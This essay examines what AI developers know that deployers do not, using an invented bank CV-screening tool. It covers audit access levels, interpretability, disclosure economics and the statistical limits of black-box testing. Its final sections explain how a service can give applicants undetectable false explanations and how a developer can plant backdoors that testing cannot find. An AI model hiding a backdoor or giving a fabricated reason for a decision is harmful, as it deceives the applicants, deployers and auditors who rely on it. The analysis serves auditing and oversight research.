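# What AI developers know about their models that deployers do not, and whether interpretability can narrow the gap

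## What model developers know and deployers do not

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It gets its abilities from training on huge collections of writing, not from rules written by programmers. Training one of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Few organisations can afford that, so products in healthcare, finance, education and many other fields now rely on a small number of models. The company that trains a model is its developer. An organisation that uses or builds on a model it did not train is a deployer.

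A model's developer chose its training data, ran the tests and holds its files, while a deployer typically has only a paid account to use it. This epistemic asymmetry covers both what each side already knows and what each could find out if it tried. It matters because deployers often have to answer to customers, courts and regulators for what the model does. This raises the questions of whether deployers could realistically check the model's behaviour themselves, and whether interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could help them.

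### From training to a shortlist

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen job applications. It pays to use the model through an API, which lets the bank's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The case is invented but realistic. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a compliance checklist for such a system, developed with a bank's software and compliance teams (several of the paper's authors work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo). The system extracts structured facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each candidate against the job, and ranks the candidates into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. A single language model can handle several of these stages. EU law would call the bank a "downstream provider", because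 it built the system, and its human resources department the "deployer". Here, "deployer" means the whole bank unless the text says otherwise.

Long before the bank is involved, the developer assembles the pre-training data, an enormous body of text. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, and each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whatever the text contains about careers, colleges and gaps in employment can affect how the model later scores a CV. The developer has the text and knows how it acquired and filtered it, while the bank has at most a summary.

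The developer then trains the model further, a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions, say, or refuses certain requests. Some choices made at this stage, such as how the model should treat a mention of ethnicity, could directly affect hiring. The developer has the examples, the instructions behind them, the earlier versions of the model and the results of its own tests, and it knows which safety problems came up. It publishes part of this information with the model in a report called a system card. If the card doesn't mention Italian CVs for branch-manager jobs, the bank cannot tell whether anyone ever tested the model on them.

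When the bank sends in a CV, the model runs on hardware that the bank does not control. It computes activations, the intermediate values for that input on the way to an answer. The developer could record and study these, but the bank gets only a score and perhaps some chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

The bank writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions that go in ahead of every CV and tell the model how to score it. But the developer may add instructions and filters around the model that the bank cannot see. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes AI services as chains of components with different owners, each of whom can typically see and control only their own part. In its made-up example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds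 recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each part may have worked as its owner intended.

The bank can log its own inputs and outputs, but the developer can examine logs from all its customers, as far as its contracts allow. It might notice the same fault at forty employers, when the bank would see only one odd score.

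### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can learn depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the usual access levels from software security testing and adds a category, "outside-the-box", for everything around the model.

| Level | What it opens | What the bank could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Compare scores for CVs that differ in one detail |
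| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, or some activations | See how close a score of 6 came to being a 7 |
| White-box | All weights and activations | Look inside the model for traces of a candidate's gender, and try to remove them |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, internal test results, logs, interviews with staff | Find out what the data contained and whether anyone tested for bias in hiring |

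White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor can therefore have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training text, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes as typical of a white-box audit. Papers also define the categories somewhat differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on one's own data) as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Readers of an audit described as "white-box" may therefore need to check what access the auditors had.

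In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the access evaluators get to a model, the information they get about it, and the time they have to test it, all of which vary. They note that Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bank has more time, since it can go on testing for as long as it pays. But it has only black-box access and should probably not expect more, because Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that even specialist evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals.

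### What an audit can ask

An audit is a structured check on whether a system meets a set of requirements. An auditor has three different questions to ask about the bank's screening tool, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

The most obvious gap is in knowledge of how the model will behave. The bank can test its CV-screening model with only its API account. It can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, or remove one item at a time and see how the score changes (an ablation test, which Punzi and colleagues suggest as evidence when the model is closed). These tests examine the system the bank actually uses, which is a large part of why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as the minimum in any audit. But nobody can try every possible CV, so testers choose the inputs that seem relevant to them, and Casper and colleagues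 point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested models on hiring decisions. Earlier studies had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remove demographic bias in controlled tests, but such instructions failed when the task included realistic detail. Models could also infer a candidate's demographics from cues such as college affiliation and become biased as a result, with no sign of this in their written reasoning. A bank that tested for bias by swapping only the candidates' names and reading the model's explanations would probably have missed the problem.

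Another question is which data made the model behave this way. Suppose the bank finds that scores drop for graduates of a certain college. The cause might be a few thousand forum posts, a skew in the post-training examples, or a weak correlation across all the training data. It is hard to tell these apart through API calls. According to Casper and colleagues, even white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the data without access to the data itself. Knowing the cause would be useful because the developer, unlike the bank, can change the data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

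The remaining question is which internal steps produced a given answer, such as one applicant's score, which a rejected candidate is likely to want to know. Answering it requires access to the model's activations, and the hiring study made partial progress. The researchers found directions in the models' activations (patterns across many values at once) that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. They report that bias typically fell below 1%, and always below 2.5%, with performance largely intact. These results are encouraging, but the bank could not run the procedure through an ordinary API. Removing a pattern's influence also does not show how the model got from one candidate's CV to the final score.

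Punzi and colleagues drew up 488 questions for builders of recruitment systems, one of which is whether they have "visibility on the whole computation process", including third-party components. Builders who use a closed model through an API do not have that visibility.

### Where the gap comes from

The bank's ignorance has four sources, and it's worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

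Developers already have some of the information that deployers lack and would only have to share it, but they keep it to themselves. Bengio and colleagues list the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations. Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding this information, such as intellectual property, competition and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

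Developers also withhold access to weights and activations, which the deployer, or someone on its behalf, would have to investigate before learning anything from them. Developers guard them because a leak could expose their designs or help attackers. Even fairly limited access carries some of this risk. Charnock and colleagues mention researchers who worked out details such as a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returned.

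Even if the developer agreed to both, the bank would still lack the skill and computing power to do much with what it received. Brundage and colleagues observe that specialist assessors generally have a fraction of the computing power, staff and tools that developers have, and a bank's recruitment team has even less. A bank that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines has full access to the weights and activations, but it still needs people who can interpret them, and it usually lacks the training data. If it rents the open model from a vendor instead, the software around the model can remain as opaque as before, as Neumann and Singh point out.

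Lastly, some facts about a model are unknown even to its developer. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to Bengio and colleagues, partly because models spread what they represent across so many components. Developers also cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training. This shared ignorance is not strictly an asymmetry, but the developer is far better placed to reduce it, and outsiders can easily mistake it for secrecy. A bank that demands the reason for a score may be asking for something the developer does not have.

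Deployers also know things that developers do not. The bank knows which jobs it is filling, who applies, in what languages, how many people a given cut-off excludes, and whether its recruiters ever overrule the ranking. It knows, or can find out, how earlier hires turned out. The developer sees little of this, and it cannot test for every use in every sector before release. What happens in use can matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. So even a developer with perfect knowledge of its own model would need the bank's information to know whether the shortlist is fair.

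### Three senses of "structural"

People who think the gap will remain however good interpretability becomes tend to call it structural. The word covers three different claims.

A deployer may be unable to learn something about a model for three different reasons. The first is that no method could reveal it. For example, testing a model on a finite set of CVs cannot, without further assumptions, rule out a strange response to some other CV. The second is cost. Retraining a model without certain documents, to see what changes, would answer many questions about data, but each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody will spend that for one bank's shortlist of job applicants. The third is that the developer could afford to close the gap but chooses not to, because rivals would learn its methods or claimants would learn what the data contained.

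Each of these needs its own argument. Cheaper methods would reduce the cost but would not change developers' interests, which are more likely to respond to laws, contracts and large customers. Neither cheaper methods nor outside pressure would remove a limit in principle, although answering an easier question is sometimes good enough. Some of what nobody knows today may be unknown only because the research is young.

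To narrow the gap, interpretability would have to explain specific behaviour, such as why a particular applicant received a particular score, and accurately describe what the model computed. Deployers would also have to be able to afford these explanations and check them. Either developers would have to give deployers access to the model's weights and activations, or someone the deployer has reason to trust would have to examine the model and share the explanations.

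## Arguments that the gap is permanent, and the replies

Philosophers and economists had reasons to expect gaps of this kind to last long before large language models existed. The philosophers were writing about computer simulations and about laypeople who rely on experts, and the economists were writing about used cars. Their arguments also apply to the bank and its CV-screening model, some better than others. Interpretability research has since raised the additional worry that better tools might leave deployers even further behind.

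### Models too large to follow

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret. The people affected may lack the skill to read it. Or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow it. Secrecy and lack of skill leave a deployer knowing less than a developer. Laws, contracts and hiring can reduce both, but opacity from scale looks more permanent.

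The strictest version of this idea comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. For a simulation, these are roughly the steps that someone would cite to justify the result. Applied to the bank, the argument goes:

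1. The computation behind a single score has far more steps than any human could examine.
2. To know why the model gave that score, a person must know all the relevant steps.
3. So nobody at the bank can ever know why the model gave that score.

The first premise is true, since a model with billions of weights does billions of small calculations for every word it writes. But the developer's engineers are human too, so they would be as ignorant as the bank's staff. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers typically have all of a system's parameter values (for a language model, its weights) and are still often the first to ask for further explanation. If the argument were sound, it would still matter, because interpretability could then give neither side the reason for a score, but it wouldn't show that the developer has something the bank can never get.

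The second premise is weaker than it looks. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) split "knowing the steps" into having access to them and being able to check them in a finite time. They point out that someone who understands an adding circuit can treat the whole circuit as one step. So the more a person understands, the fewer steps they have to check. Humphreys himself accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate.

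Zednik takes Humphreys's "impossible" in a practical sense, as depending on a person's time, money and computing power. More efficient tools would then make less impossible. San Pedro likewise argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. On these readings, essential opacity is mostly a problem of limited resources, and research can reduce the resources needed.

In *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, Tan and Liu (2025) argue for a stricter limit. The tools researchers use to explain a model are often orders of magnitude smaller than the model, and Tan and Liu doubt that such small tools can faithfully explain behaviour that arises from a trillion parameters. If researchers use a larger model as the explainer, someone then has to explain that larger model.

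They offer no proof or experiment for this, and a difference in size isn't enough to establish it. A table of the products of every pair of whole numbers below one million would have a trillion entries, yet the method of long multiplication fits on a page and produces all of them. The more regular something is, the shorter its explanation can be. Language models presumably contain both regularity and clutter, but the proportion is unclear.

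A short explanation can also be enough to answer a narrow question. In the hiring study, the directions for race and gender were tiny compared with the models that contained them, and neutralising them removed most of the measured bias. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that small descriptions always lose what matters, but the directions do leave out nearly everything else about how a model gave a CV a score of 6.

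The regress seems less serious, because people can test an explainer's predictions without understanding the explainer. If a larger model's explanation implies that a candidate would have scored 7 without a gap in employment, the bank can delete the gap and check the new score. This works only for explanations with consequences the bank can observe. The bank would need access to the activations to check an explanation of them.

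Tan and Liu's argument about sensitivity is stronger. Small changes in wording can change a model's output considerably, so an explanation of one CV's score may be of little use for the next. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data from different random starting points can develop different internal representations. Researchers might therefore have to redo their explanations for every new version of a model, which could take a lot of work but doesn't make explanation impossible.

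An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would write explanations of several lengths for the same behaviour, use each to predict how the model responds to new CVs or changes in its activations, and measure how quickly the errors shrink as the explanations get longer. If the errors that matter to applicants stayed large at every length a person could read, Tan and Liu would be right about that behaviour.

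### Relying on experts

Even if a developer published a complete explanation of its model, the bank would still have to decide whether to believe it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes four ways a layperson can fall short of an expert. The layperson has not done the inquiry behind the expert's belief, may be unable to do it, may be unable to judge the evidence it produced, and may not even understand that evidence. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the belief. The layperson can also ask a second expert about the first, but would then be relying on the second.

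The gap between a bank and the developer of the model it deploys appears to be permanent, because the bank cannot judge the developer's evidence. Anyone who could judge it on the bank's behalf would be another expert whom the bank cannot fully check, so the bank will always depend on somebody's word. Interpretability may even add to this dependence, since the bank would also have to take a specialist's word for any explanation in terms of activations.

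Hardwig did not think such dependence was irrational. He thought people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts. *Epistemic Dependence* also makes the stronger claim that B's reasons are not evidence for the belief itself, which *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes. Whichever paper is right, it may be reasonable for the bank to believe something about the model that it cannot check.

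But the bank needs more than Hardwig's formula provides. It needs reasons to believe that the developer knows what it is talking about and is sharing that knowledge with the bank. Reasons to believe the second are harder to find because the developer is selling the model. An outside assessor with no stake in the sale would help, but the bank would then need reasons to trust the assessor.

Durán and Formanek offer a way to depend less on anyone's account of the model. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this with an espresso machine. After a good cup today, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if it isn't. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer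 simulations and give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Some of these sources suit the bank better than others.

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. The bank can verify its own software, but nobody ever specified how the weights should judge a CV, so there is nothing to verify them against. Validation compares results with the world. The bank could compare scores with how well its hires later performed, though it would learn little about the people it rejected.
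- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether models with different structures give the same result. In one of Durán and Formanek's examples, a team compared two epidemic simulations, one of which represented individual Italians while the other worked with populations in a grid of map cells. The bank could put the same CVs through models from several developers. If the models all learned from similar text, however, they may share a bias, and their agreement would mean little.
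- **A history of successes and failures.** The bank can build up a record of how the tool performs, which is useful until the developer changes the model.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because individual experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also want reasons to believe each of these sources is reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. So Hardwig's problem comes back, but in a more manageable form, because the bank now relies partly on tests it ran itself. Another difficulty is that reliability only measures how often a tool is right. A tool that ranks candidates well 95 times in 100 can still have rejected a particular applicant for a bad reason, and she will want to know about her own case.

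Another reply is that the bank may not need most of what the developer knows. Zednik uses the example of a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. The teller who types in an application needs to know what goes in and what comes out. An examiner who looks for discrimination needs to know why the system gives the scores it does, in terms of facts about the world, such as whether it associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. Only the engineers need to know how the system works internally, because they have to change it. Zednik observes that for several of the others, making the system transparent means "looking out" at the world it learned from and operates in.

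This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a deployer must know everything the developer knows, but some answers in terms of the world are ambiguous. If the bank learned only that a certain college lowered a score, it couldn't tell whether the model had treated the college as a sign of a weaker degree or, as in the hiring study, of the candidate's demographics. Tests with carefully varied CVs might show which, but looking at the activations could be more direct.

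To measure how much this dependence matters, researchers could plant known faults in copies of a model and ask two teams to find them. One team would have what a deployer has: an API account, a track record and explanations in terms of what the CVs contain. The other would have the developer's files and internal tools. If the first team found nearly all the faults that could harm applicants, the rest of the gap would matter little to the bank. If it kept missing one kind of fault, the bank would know that it needs someone with better access to check for that kind.

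### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer may prefer not to share something it knows, even if the bank could easily understand it. Disclosure can help rivals and attackers, and it can give people who sue the developer a written record of faults it knew about. A breakthrough in interpretability might even leave the developer with more information that it would rather not share.

When buyers cannot judge quality, the best sellers can be driven out of the market. The classic account is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. Suppose that a sound model is worth 100 to the bank, an unsound one is worth 20, and half of the models on offer are sound. The bank cannot tell which are which, so it pays at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A developer whose sound model costs 70 to supply, perhaps because of careful data filtering and testing,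 would lose at least 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Only unsound models remain, and once the bank realises this, it pays no more than 20. If the bank could recognise a sound model, it and the developer could agree on a price of 85 and each be 15 better off.

This outcome isn't inevitable. If a share *s* of the models is sound, the bank will pay up to 20 + 80*s*, which reaches 70 when *s* is 62.5%. Developers of sound models can afford to stay above that share, but below it they leave, which lowers both the share and the price further. A real developer might instead keep selling its model and cut the filtering and testing that customers never see, which would be just as bad for the bank.

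When a service runs on the developer's machines, there is the further problem that a buyer who tested a good model last week may be using a worse one today. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's reasoning to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents, and notes that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement. The paper lists the remedies economists have proposed for such markets: signals of quality from sellers, screening by buyers, and reputation built over repeated dealings.

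The main reply to the pessimistic view comes from the theory of voluntary disclosure, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove how good their products are, the best ones will do so, and buyers will then think less of those who stay silent. Suppose five models are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to the bank. If every developer keeps quiet, the bank pays the average, 60. The developer of the best model can get up to 100 by proving its worth, so it does, and the average of the silent four falls to 50. This gives the developer of the model worth 80 even more reason to speak. The average falls to 40, then to 30, until only the developer of the worst model is silent and the bank can infer that its model is worth 20.

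This chain of disclosures, known as unravelling, depends on quality being verifiable and disclosure costing nothing, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains. In practice, disclosure has costs, including lost secrecy, security risks and liability. If disclosing costs each of the five developers 25, the makers of the two best models still disclose. The developer of the model worth 60 does not, because it would end up with 60 − 25 = 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent with the bottom two. Three of the five models therefore remain unexplained, and the bank cannot tell them apart.

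Erlei and colleagues report that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers reveal good news selectively, bury or delay bad news, or make their products hard to compare. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to disclose and others often do not. Compulsory labels shift demand more. Prominent hygiene grades improved practices at restaurants and sent customers to the better restaurants. Public report cards for healthcare providers also had an effect, but part of the effect was that providers selected patients by risk. A developer could do something similar by choosing which tests to report.

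Verification is the harder condition to meet for AI models. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) proposes that buyers test a model on their own data before they pay. But chance affects the results, so it is hard to set a pass mark, and a seller who learns what a particular buyer wants may be able to tailor its deception. Such a test could let the bank check a claim about accuracy on its own CVs, but not a claim that the developer saw no signs of bias during training or that the training data left out certain documents. Interpretability would strengthen the case for disclosure if it let someone other than the developer confirm such claims from the model itself.

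Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on buyers. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could delegate any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, on which a third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones. When six of the ten were bad, four good systems and two bad ones had high scores, so choosing a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to about 67%. When nine were bad, it raised the chance from 10% to only 25%.

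The accuracy scores improved participants' results enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. This suggests that buyers can benefit from information that is far from complete. Another group saw everything they needed to identify the good systems, which were right 90% of the time, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to those systems and earned around 20% less than they could have. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and a bank with a compliance team may behave differently. The experimenters also set the prices and decided what to reveal, so the results don't show whether real developers would disclose anything.

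Better evidence would come from how developers behave once checking becomes cheaper. If they began to publish unfavourable results that outsiders could confirm, and customers avoided developers that stayed silent, disclosure would be working roughly as disclosure theory predicts. If developers could still stay silent without losing customers, deployers would need laws or contracts to get the information.

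### Whoever holds the weights learns first

The last argument is that progress in interpretability could widen the gap. Interpretability tools need a model's weights and activations, so the developer of a closed model learns something from each improvement immediately, while the deployer learns only what the developer passes on.

One reply is that researchers publish their methods, so anyone can use them on a model whose weights are available. This is a good answer for a bank that runs an open-weight model and employs people who can use the tools, but it is less helpful for a bank with an API account, which doesn't have the weights. Some findings about open models may also hold for the closed model that bank uses. However, Tan and Liu cite evidence that even models trained on the same data can differ internally, which is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

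The other reply is that developers can share what they find without sharing the weights. Suppose the bank wants answers to 100 questions about its model. The developer can answer 30 of them, and the bank can answer 10. New tools let the developer answer 70, and it shares 25 answers that the bank did not have. The gap has grown from 20 questions to 35, but the bank can now answer 35 questions instead of 10.

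Whether the bank is better off depends on what it needs the answers for. If it has to explain a shortlist to applicants, only its own knowledge matters, and it knows more than before. If it is negotiating price or who pays when something goes wrong, the developer's growing lead in knowledge could hurt it, especially if the developer chose which 25 answers to share. The bank can also benefit without learning anything, because a developer that finds a bias may fix it.

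The widening argument is plausible about the size of the gap, but it doesn't follow that deployers lose out. To find out, someone would have to ask developers and deployers the same questions about the same models over several years, and record what each could answer and how long the developers' findings took to reach the deployers. Knowing which findings never reached them would be particularly useful, because a developer that is six months ahead on everything is less of a problem for the bank than one that shares most findings promptly but withholds those about hiring.

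## Mathematical limits on auditing a model

Researchers have proved several limits on what people can learn about a model. Some apply only to people with black-box access, like the bank's staff. Others also apply to the developer, so those limits can't explain why the developer knows more. Each proof depends on assumptions, some of which fit a CV-screening tool much better than others.

### Rare faults

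Suppose the model makes a certain mistake on a fraction *p* of requests, and the bank tests it on *n* CVs. If the tests are independent, the probability that the bank sees no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the largest *p* the bank can't rule out is about 3/*n*.

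After *n* tests without a failure, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to safety tests of AI models and traces it to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. If the bank runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it screens 50,000 CVs a year, up to 50 of them could still go wrong.

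If a fault affects 1 in 100,000 requests, the bank has only about a 3% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 tests (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰). It would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. A developer that sees a billion requests can expect 10,000 cases.

The same rule applies to the developer as to the bank, but the developer's *n* is far larger. The developer may still not know about the 10,000 cases, because crashes and insults are easy to spot in a log but an unfair score of 6 looks just like a fair one. The bank has this problem too. It could probably afford 300,000 API calls, but it would also need 300,000 realistic CVs and a way to decide whether each score was right.

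A clean run should reassure the bank less when the fault would be rarer. Suppose an auditor thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then runs 520 tests (the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests) without a failure. By Kaur's formula, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

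A few well-chosen tests can provide more evidence than many ordinary ones. In a made-up example of Kaur's, an attack procedure produces a failure 90% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if its risk is acceptable. A single clean result from this procedure is as much evidence that the risk is acceptable as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts that fail at a rate of 0.1% on the dangerous model and 0.05% on the acceptable one. But an attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence either way, however often it succeeds. So the bank should concentrate its tests on the faults it has reason to suspect, which the developer's records would help it identify.

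Testers can also get more out of each query. A model that gives a safe answer once might give a dangerous one if asked the same thing 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad output, and used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger one. They converted each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and found that the highest scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to make the forecast.

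For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces a bad output one time in 1,000, and the worst query in 1,000 produces one one time in 100. The line then predicts that the worst query in 100,000 will produce one about 13% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

This gets around the 3/*n* rule because the tester learns something from queries that never visibly fail, but it works less well for a deployer. Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words. An API may not return these, and without them the deployer has to send every query many times. The forecasts also depend on the worst cases in the small test being milder versions of those in use. If the model fails only on CVs that contain a certain phrase, and no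 test CV contains it, the tester may have nothing to extrapolate from.

### When tests differ from real use

All of this arithmetic assumes that the test CVs resemble the ones the bank will receive. Suppose the model fails on every applicant who went through a certain training scheme, as 1 in 10,000 past applicants did. If the bank takes 3,000 test CVs from past applicants, there is a 74% chance that none of them mentions the scheme (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If the model then passes every test, the bank will put the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the bank opens branches in a region where 1 in 10 applicants has been through the scheme, the true rate there will be 10%.

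*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalises this problem to any model whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If the condition arises in a fraction *ε* of tests, the probability that it arises in none of *m* tests is (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. The paper proves that for every method of estimating risk from black-box tests, there are models on which the average error is at least a fixed multiple of this probability. Extra tests help little until the expected number of tests in which the condition arises, *m* × *ε*, is well above one, and in the bank's case it is 0.3.

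This limit applies to black-box testers. Someone with access to the weights and activations might notice that the model treats the training scheme oddly before a CV mentions it, and the paper lists interpretability among the extra safeguards needed in such cases. It also lists monitoring the model in use, which the bank is in a better position to do than the developer, because it knows that it is about to recruit in a new region and can add CVs from there to its tests.

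### One explanation from a remote service

A rejected applicant may ask for a reason, and whoever runs the system can supply one. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns a woman away because of her skin colour but tells her it was because of her white shoes. She can see that her shoes are white, but not whether he let in other people with white shoes.

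Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a service making yes-or-no decisions can always give an applicant a false explanation that she cannot detect. They divide the facts about her into legitimate ones, such as experience, and ones whose use the service wants to hide, such as sex. A dishonest service decides using both, then explains the decision with a different model that uses only the legitimate facts and gives the same answer for her. Such a model always exists because it has to match only one decision, and exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on the legitimate facts would match it. The applicant can check only whether the explanation is consistent with her details and the decision, and it is consistent with both.

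The proof assumes that the service is willing to lie and that the applicant sees only her own details, her result and the explanation. Comparing two or more decisions can reveal the lie. If two people have the same legitimate facts but receive different decisions, the service must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that any model that uses the hidden facts has at least one such pair among its possible inputs. A tester who tried every input would be certain to find one, but nobody can try every possible CV.

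To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They then swapped four sensitive details between customers' profiles: employment, age, whether the person was a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and personal status. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, but swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They conclude that a tester who wants 99% confidence would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Their detection rates actually imply about 106 and 1,700, and the published figures fit 99.9% confidence.

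One applicant can't reach numbers like these, but the bank can, because it can send as many altered CVs through the API as it is willing to pay for. The proof therefore matters more for the applicant than for the bank. Still, the bank shouldn't accept a single explanation from its developer as evidence, and applicants have the same reason to be wary of one from the bank. Failing to find a pair also proves little by itself, because the 3/*n* rule applies here.

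Language models make the comparison harder. The same CV can receive different scores on different runs, so the bank would have to repeat each test to be sure that a difference wasn't chance. The bank would also have to decide which facts are legitimate and which are forbidden. If it counts an applicant's college as legitimate, and the model marks down graduates of a certain college because of who tends to study there, its tests will find no incoherent pair. Access to the weights would let an auditor compare the explanation with the model that made the decision, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was fair to use the college.

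Le Merrer and Trédan add that a service can limit or block the queries of anyone who seems to be testing it. They suggest that users pool their observations, or that researchers develop cryptographic proofs that an explanation is genuine.

### Backdoors

A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor in the model itself. A backdoor is a mechanism that lets someone who knows its secret change the model's output by slightly changing the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly altering the amount they ask for.

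Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious developer can put a backdoor into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that black-box testing won't reveal. Without the developer's secret key, no tester with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. A deployer can improve its chances of finding ordinary rare faults by running more tests, but no feasible number of tests would reveal this kind of backdoor.

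The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge in a reasonable time without the signer's key. Mathematicians haven't proved that such signatures exist, but much of online banking relies on the same assumption.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also proves a much narrower result for auditors who have all the weights and the training data. No efficient method can tell whether a model has a backdoor, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: those built on a technique called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. It also depends on different assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Large language models have many layers and learn differently, so this proof doesn't show that an auditor with the weights of such a model must fail.

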